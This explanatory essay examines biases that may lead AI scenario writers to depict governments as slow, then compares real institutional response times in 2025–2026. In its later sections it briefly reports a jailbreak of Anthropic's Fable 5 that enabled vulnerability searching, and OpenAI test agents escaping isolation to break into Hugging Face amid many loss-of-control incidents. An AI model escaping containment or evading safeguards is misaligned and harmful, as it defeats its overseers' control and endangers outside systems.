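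A short formula described the answers well, according to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the true series was

$$y = e^{bx},$$

people continued it as though it were

$$\hat{y} = \alpha e^{\beta b x},$$

where α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2. In other words, they used less than a fifth of the true exponent. Take a quantity that doubles five times. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the true and the expected growth are

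$$2^5 = 32 \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{0.2 \times 5} = 2.$$

At the lower rate calculated earlier, effective computing power grows 1,728-fold in three years. Somebody with the same bias would expect it to grow only about 4.4-fold.

The bias also seems to affect how people handle money. In American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s, people estimated the total repayment on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and the interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may call this 20 per cent, but the true annual rate is about 35 per cent because the debt shrinks with every payment. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with more of the bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences between them.

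The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists test people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth on something that frightened them. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent on average. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals, which suggests that political messages, as well as difficulty with arithmetic, affected the guesses.

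Lammers and colleagues also tested two corrections. A three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days made people's estimates of past growth more accurate. In the other test, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them first wrote down four intermediate figures, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of participants who estimated only the final figure. Both corrections also increased support for social distancing.

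The way growth is presented also affects how accurately people estimate it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described the same epidemic to one group as growing by 26 per cent a day and to another as doubling every three days. The correct answer was about a million cases either way, but the median guess was 15,000 in the group given the growth rate and 256,000 in the group given the doubling time. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 participants during the pandemic, predictions were close to correct when the graphs used a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth looks like a straight line. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, had found that people made considerably smaller errors when shown a falling series instead of a rising one.

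People who write about AI already use many of these aids. They quote doubling times and draw logarithmic charts, and falling prices are central to Forethought's argument. A dated narrative also makes its author work in steps, much like the more accurate group in the pandemic experiment. *AI 2027* had to set a pace of research for March 2027 before it could set one for June. This may have helped it avoid the bias, at least in the AI half of the story.

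### How well forecasters have done

Forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low, as growth bias would predict. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

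Shorter-range forecasts have sometimes been much more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. They expected 60 per cent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. Epoch AI first reported a best score of 66.3 per cent and called the forecast fairly close, but later corrected the score to 72.6.

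Growth bias probably explains only part of these misses. A benchmark score can't rise above 100 per cent, so predicting one isn't like continuing an exponential series. Forecasters may also have been cautious because they had heard too many exaggerated claims about AI.

The term "superforecaster" comes from tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, in which forecasters were scored on many questions about whether a government would do something by a certain date. Those scores are relevant here, but predicting whether two countries will sign a treaty before June is a different skill from predicting how fast a parliament would work with superhuman advisers. The first is easier to learn from experience, because no parliament has ever had such advisers.

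A closer equivalent to Todd's comparison would collect dated forecasts of AI laws, executive orders and treaties and record whether each measure came earlier or later than expected. If governments also moved sooner than forecasters expected, slow governments in scenarios would look like part of a general tendency to underestimate change. The scenarios' contrast between slow governments and fast AI would look justified if governments were late while AI was early. Kokotajlo's 2021 story offers a small hint, since its predictions about society were less accurate than those about technology, but those errors may not have come from making institutions too slow.

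*Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet. Such overconfidence may keep people from checking their intuitions. A writer who feels sure that Congress is slow may never look up how long past bills took to pass, although the experiment didn't test beliefs about institutions.

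### Animals from other planets

In 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to invent animals for a distant planet. Most of the animals had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, even when he asked the students to be as imaginative as they could. Ward called this structured imagination, meaning that people build new ideas in predictable ways from what they already know.

In a later version, 71 students drew an animal from a planet very different from Earth. Of the drawings, 99 per cent had at least one familiar sense organ, 97 per cent had a limb, wing or fin, and 91 per cent were symmetrical. Afterwards, 63 per cent of the students said that particular Earth animals had influenced them. Judges rated these students' creatures 3.18 out of 7 for originality on average, against 4.34 for the rest.

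The students mostly based their imaginary creatures on animals that come to mind quickly. When a separate group of 30 people listed the first 20 animals they could think of, the animals that appeared often and early were also the students' most common models. How typical an animal seemed made little difference. Humans were the exception to the link between the lists and the creatures. Only one person listed humans, but 12 of the 71 students based their creature on a human, more than on any other species.

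People still borrowed from familiar designs when those designs were impractical. In another experiment, 135 students designed tools for intelligent aliens, and about half of them learned that the aliens had no arms or legs. In this group, 72 per cent borrowed from a tool on Earth, compared with 64 per cent of the others, but they altered what they borrowed. Only 23 per cent of their tools had handles, compared with 73 per cent in the other group, and 39 per cent had mouthpieces. The FDA in *AI 2027* is a little like one of these tools, since its new AI staff work in recognisably the same agency.

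Instructions can weaken the pattern, but not by much. In a third experiment, 203 students invented fruit. Among those given no special instructions, 66 per cent relied on fruit or other plants from Earth. Among those asked to be as creative as possible, 62 per cent did, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure was 48 per cent among those told to use their wildest imagination and not to feel bound by what fruit is like on Earth. If scenario writers behave the same way, urging them to think boldly about 2030 won't do much to change how they depict Congress, though telling them that it needn't work as it does now might do more.

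*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that the materials in studies of this kind themselves bring familiar examples to mind. To reduce this effect, its experiment used abstract shapes, and participants had to invent another member of the group. Ward's results give the objection some support, since students relied more on birds when he told them that a creature had feathers.

The objection weakens the claim that imagination always works this way, but it matters less for scenario writers, who get the same kind of cue whenever they write "Congress". The name brings to mind two chambers, committee hearings and a familiar pace. A writer who started from the task, such as deciding what AI companies may do, might imagine a different body to do it.

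### Expecting to stay the same

People may also underestimate change in themselves. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. In the main personality study, 7,519 people filled in a short questionnaire about their current personality. Half then answered it as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change for the next decade than people ten years older reported for the same decade of life.

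A smaller study of 170 people measured the error in money. On average, people would pay $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play in the next week. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people may find a change hard to imagine and so conclude that it is unlikely. The same mistake could lead the writer of a post-AGI scenario to leave a legislature working as it does today.

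The main dispute is about what the surveys measured. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, a British Psychological Society article, points out that the researchers didn't follow anyone for ten years to check their predictions. They instead compared participants' answers with a separate survey that measured people's personalities twice, about nine years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, that survey gave 0.52, participants' memories of their past selves gave 0.51, and their predictions gave 0.65. But the two surveys used different questionnaires.

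Jarrett also relays a subtler objection, that a sensible forecast can look like an illusion. Suppose a woman is equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less. Her best single prediction is no change, although she will certainly change by a point. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking in which direction. Those asked about the future still expected less change than those asked about the past reported.

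Later researchers had both predictions and results for the same people. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used a survey that asked 2,390 Americans to rate their lives from 0 to 10 three times, about nine years apart. Only 36 per cent had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were right and 26 per cent had expected too much. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the survey and found that people underestimated how much their satisfaction would change, in either direction.

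Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, showed that people underestimated how much their satisfaction would change when the direction of change was ignored. It moved by 0.97 points on average, and they had predicted 0.82. When rises counted as positive and falls as negative, people had expected too much improvement. Both calculations can be right, but a difference of 0.15 points on an 11-point scale is a weak basis for a theory about how writers imagine parliaments. Jarrett also doubted whether the effect extends from people's views of themselves to their views of others or of human culture.

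Scenario writers also face the problem of direction. AI could speed Congress up by doing staff work or slow it down by fuelling disputes. A writer who can't tell which effect would be larger may reasonably keep Congress's pace unchanged in a single story, but a set of scenarios can show both a faster and a slower Congress.

### Habit or choice

Exponential growth bias could explain forecasts that underrate AI. It is a poor explanation for *AI 2027*, because people who couldn't follow exponential growth would be unlikely to write about an AI workforce for which a year passes every week. The bias could still enter later, if an author follows the growth in AI's abilities but doesn't work out what congressional staff could do with them.

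Ward's results fit these scenarios more closely. His students made one part of a world strange and filled in the rest from memory, and a scenario with 300,000 AI researchers and an ordinary Congress combines the strange and the familiar in the same way. But Earth's animals are very weak evidence about life on another planet, while the Congress of 2026 is excellent evidence about the Congress of 2027. Copying it is therefore sensible in a short scenario and harder to defend in one that runs to 2040. Ward also studied what people's inventions looked like, not how fast they worked, so a writer could fit the pattern he found by keeping both chambers of Congress and still have them pass a law in a day.

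There seems to be no experiment on people who write AI scenarios. The nearest evidence suggests that skill and practice wouldn't fully protect them from relying on familiar examples. Ward found structured imagination among science fiction authors, and other researchers found that design engineers copied features of an example they had just seen, even when told not to. Scenario writers read each other's work, so one author's depiction of a slow Congress could pass to the next without either thinking about it.

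Writers can also depict a familiar Congress deliberately. They may want congressional staff to keep reading and to take a warning more seriously because they recognise their workplace. They may also hold institutions constant so that readers can see what AI alone would change. The Government Office for Science and RAND both stated their simplifying assumptions about politics. When writers don't explain their choices, readers might not be able to tell whether a familiar Congress is deliberate or a habit.

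Asking the authors, especially any who kept early drafts, would help show whether they made Congress slow out of habit. Someone who chose a slow Congress should be able to describe the faster one they rejected. An experiment could also give two groups of writers the same opening chapters and tell one group not to feel bound by how Congress works now. If that group wrote a much faster Congress than the other, habit would be a likely explanation for the slower one. If both groups kept Congress slow and gave the same checkable causes, the case for habit would be much weaker.

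## How fast governments and AI companies acted in 2025 and 2026

Readers can also compare the speeds depicted in scenarios with how fast real institutions have acted. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two most powerful models, three days after the public release of one of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, portrays political institutions as much slower in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

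The table compares that order with other decisions and with two actions by AI agents. An emergency law from 2020 and a boardroom dispute from 2023 show how fast a legislature and a board can act.

| What happened | Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Start of the intrusion, July 2026 | End of the intrusion | About 2.5 days |
| The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Order, 12 June | 3 days |
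| OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and takes him back | Dismissal, November 2023 | Return | Under a week |
| Anthropic's agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Start of the project | Finished proof, 2026 | 11 days |
| Congress passes the CARES Act | National emergency, 13 March 2020 | Signature, 27 March | 14 days |
| Anthropic's models return to all users | Order, 12 June 2026 | Access restored, 1 July | 19 days |
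| Outside investigators report on the break-in | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Report, 26 August | 36 days |
| Anthropic announces a delay in training | Amodei's call for a slowdown, 12 September 2026 | Announcement, 30 November | 79 days |
| California sues OpenAI over the break-in | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Lawsuit, 16 November | 118 days |
| The EU passes its AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
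| Governments agree to draft rules on autonomous weapons | Decision to hold talks, 2013 | Agreement, 21 November 2026 | 13 years |

A list like this over-represents quick decisions. Newspapers give more space to an order that arrives overnight than to a bill that stays in committee, and a decision nobody has made has no elapsed time to record. Suppose a government faces ten problems, deals with two within a month and has done nothing about the other eight after a year. Its finished decisions took less than a month on average, but the typical problem has waited at least a year.

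The measured speed of a response also depends on the starting point. The CARES Act became law 14 days after the emergency declaration, but 66 days after the announcement of the first confirmed American case of COVID-19. Most of the delay came before the declaration. The White House in *AI 2027* is similarly slow to recognise its problem but quick to respond.

### An order under an existing power

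The June order came about because an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. The jailbreak reportedly let the model search for software weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Amazon's chief executive told the administration. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls the administration's response a "frenzied process". A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* said the government had begged Anthropic "for hours" to cooperate before issuing the order.

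The Commerce Department could move this fast because it probably didn't have to make a new rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, effective immediately, without advance notice or public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version without the same safeguards, from everyone.

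This supports the depiction of a fast-moving executive branch in *AI 2027*, where the government's fastest actions also rely on existing powers and contracts. The White House might not recognise other dangers as quickly. Officials had a specific demonstration from a company they trusted, and it concerned hacking, which governments have worried about for decades. It would be harder to show them quickly that an AI has hidden goals.

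The order also came before the facts were settled. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said that other public models could do the same things. According to IAPP, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department allowed selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the department lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users around the world regained access the next day. By then, Anthropic had worked with the government on a better system for blocking jailbreaks.

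Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible but uncertain. The model stays on American servers when a foreigner uses it, and export controls haven't traditionally covered foreign use of an online service. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that a recent executive order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models, which is roughly what the letter imposed.

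Other quick decisions have also met resistance or been reversed. In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company asked a federal appeals court to suspend the label. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the most advanced AI models under export controls in January 2025, and according to the Harvard Law Review, the Trump administration rescinded it that May. This record gives little reason to expect companies to accept a forced merger as quietly as they do in *AI 2027*.

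A fast order can also have effects that outlast it. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, described the result as a de facto licensing system, although Congress had not voted to create one.

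### A break-in that lasted two and a half days

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

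METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed on 26 August. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The other 30 days were presumably spent arranging access, studying records and writing. AI could shorten some of that work, but OpenAI still had to agree to let the investigators in.

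California's attorney general announced an inquiry in September, sent OpenAI a subpoena on the 30th and sued 47 days later. The whole response took 118 days, about 47 times as long as the break-in. That comparison is a little unfair to the state, because the lawsuit asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and was never meant to stop the attack. The judge still has to decide. Only people or software already watching the agents could have intervened during the two and a half days of the break-in. Players in RAND's exercises reached a similar conclusion when they asked for AI to defend against AI.

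The state could also respond only to incidents it knew about. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 to the public. If so, secrecy explains much of the government's inaction on the undisclosed incidents. *AI 2027* also uses secrecy to explain why its Congress is uninformed. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had been open about the incident and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

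A response of 118 days will probably look slower in future. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a government that takes this long misses about

$$118 \times 2 = 236 \text{ days}$$

of progress at the old pace. At 50 times the old pace, the same response would miss 5,900 days, or about 16 years. The record of 2025 and 2026 can show how long institutions take, but it comes from a period when the tempo gap was much smaller than in the scenarios.

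### Congress, Brussels and Geneva

The CARES Act gave out about $2.2 trillion in loans and payments. Its sponsors introduced a version in the Senate on 19 March 2020. The Senate voted 96–0 for the final text on 25 March, and the House and the President approved it two days later. To save time, the Senate put the text into an unrelated tax bill that the House had already passed. Nearly everyone in Congress wanted to act, and most voters stood to receive money. Congress had much the same rules then as in 2026, so its procedures alone can't explain why it is slow.

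There has been no comparable agreement on AI regulation. In April 2026, Brookings noted in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still offered only "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". On 3 December, Congress was still considering stricter controls on AI chips as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The depiction of Congress in *AI 2027* fits this record well.

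Some campaigners already account for this difference in their plans. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks avoiding a catastrophe could require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months, and recommends lobbying the AI companies themselves or the state of California. Jurkovic would turn to the federal government if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that states have so far led AI regulation in America. A scenario that includes only one American legislature may therefore leave out the one most likely to act first.

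ChatGPT appeared about 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, while legislators were still working on it, so negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose AI. The Act took effect in August 2024 but originally gave companies two more years before most of it applied. European institutions can move much faster on a narrow measure that governments badly want. In 2021 they passed the law creating a COVID certificate for travellers in about three months. The seven-month ban on large open models in the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario is therefore believable as a short emergency law, but neither of these laws is a precedent for passing a complete system of AI regulation in that time.

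International agreement is even slower. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The talks require consensus, so a few reluctant countries can delay them.

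By comparison, the one-year deal in *AI 2040* looks very fast, although two governments can agree without waiting for a hundred others. In September 2026, less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less of either side than inspections do, but it is the kind of small first step that Friedman recommends.

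### Companies that held back

AI companies have also delayed their own work. On the morning of 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and has since begun doing so. Anthropic took another 79 days to announce that it had delayed training, which suggests that a company can make a public statement long before it makes a costly decision.

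Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The case shows that OpenAI's leaders can stop a release, but not how quickly they decide, because how long they deliberated isn't public. A company can also still use a model for research after withholding it from customers.

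Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

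Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates this. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can presumably start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

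Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable AI. This could matter more because the wait recurs. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the transition, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei suggests for legislation would delay it by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

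Critics find this far too little. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing slightly. But a delay that is small for a researcher may still help some institutions. An extra 37 days is longer than Congress needed for the CARES Act and about as long as METR's investigators took. It is less than a third of the time California needed to sue, and hardly matters to a legislature that takes three years to act.

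The dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 is the best evidence of how fast boards can act. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday without waiting for a quarterly meeting, so a scenario shouldn't depict a board as slow merely because boards seldom meet. But employees and investors objected strongly, and Altman was back within the week.

AI agents can now finish some large research projects in less time than most of these decisions took. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, about a quarter of the length of Anthropic's six-week delay. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun a similar project with human contributors in 2024, with five years of funding and a narrower first goal.

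Mathematics suits agents unusually well because a computer can check each step of a proof and there are no experiments to wait for. Anthropic and the government had to argue about whether Fable 5 was safe enough to sell to foreigners, because no program can check that.

### AI inside government

Governments are giving AI more of their own work, but there is little evidence that this has made them decide faster. In the Brookings study, 41 American agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times the figure for 2023. Of the uses whose stage was known, nearly 60 per cent were pilots or at an earlier stage. The count relies on agencies' own reports and leaves out the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies, which may be among the quickest to adopt AI. It also doesn't measure how much time these uses saved.

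Brookings gives procedural causes for federal agencies' slow adoption of AI. Agencies start planning their budgets 18 months before the fiscal year begins, so in April 2026 they were planning AI spending for the year starting in October 2027. If they want to collect public feedback on a new tool, they need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take six to nine months. Better AI wouldn't shorten either process much unless Congress or the White House also changed the procedure.

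Orders from the top don't necessarily speed up AI adoption. President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to modernise federal technology quickly. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that it may have slowed modernisation instead. Many recently hired AI specialists were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss when the government cut its workforce. Other employees saw AI as a threat to their jobs and had reason to delay it. In a scenario, a president might quickly decide to order every agency to adopt AI, but the order may slow adoption.

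Some officials already use AI to draft rules. ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) reported in January that the US Transportation Department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. That is a target, not a measured saving. White House review can take another 90 days, and a 60-day comment period would bring the total to

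$$30 + 90 + 60 = 180 \text{ days}.$$

If AI cut the drafting from 30 days to one, the whole process would still take 151 days.

A real law in Brazil also took far longer to enact than to draft. In 2023, ChatGPT took seconds to draft an ordinance about stolen water meters for a councillor in Porto Alegre, the Associated Press reported. Even though the council passed it unanimously in October, without knowing that an AI had written it, the ordinance did not come into force until 23 November.

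In 2025, the British government reported that its AI tool Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. A faster AI could have saved at most about two of those 24 hours, unless officials trusted it enough to check less.

In a separate British trial with 20,000 civil servants, participants estimated that Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved them 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot and found no firm evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. These tools were much weaker than the AI that advises Congress in *AI 2027*, so the results are better evidence of which steps still need people than of how much time a superhuman adviser could save.
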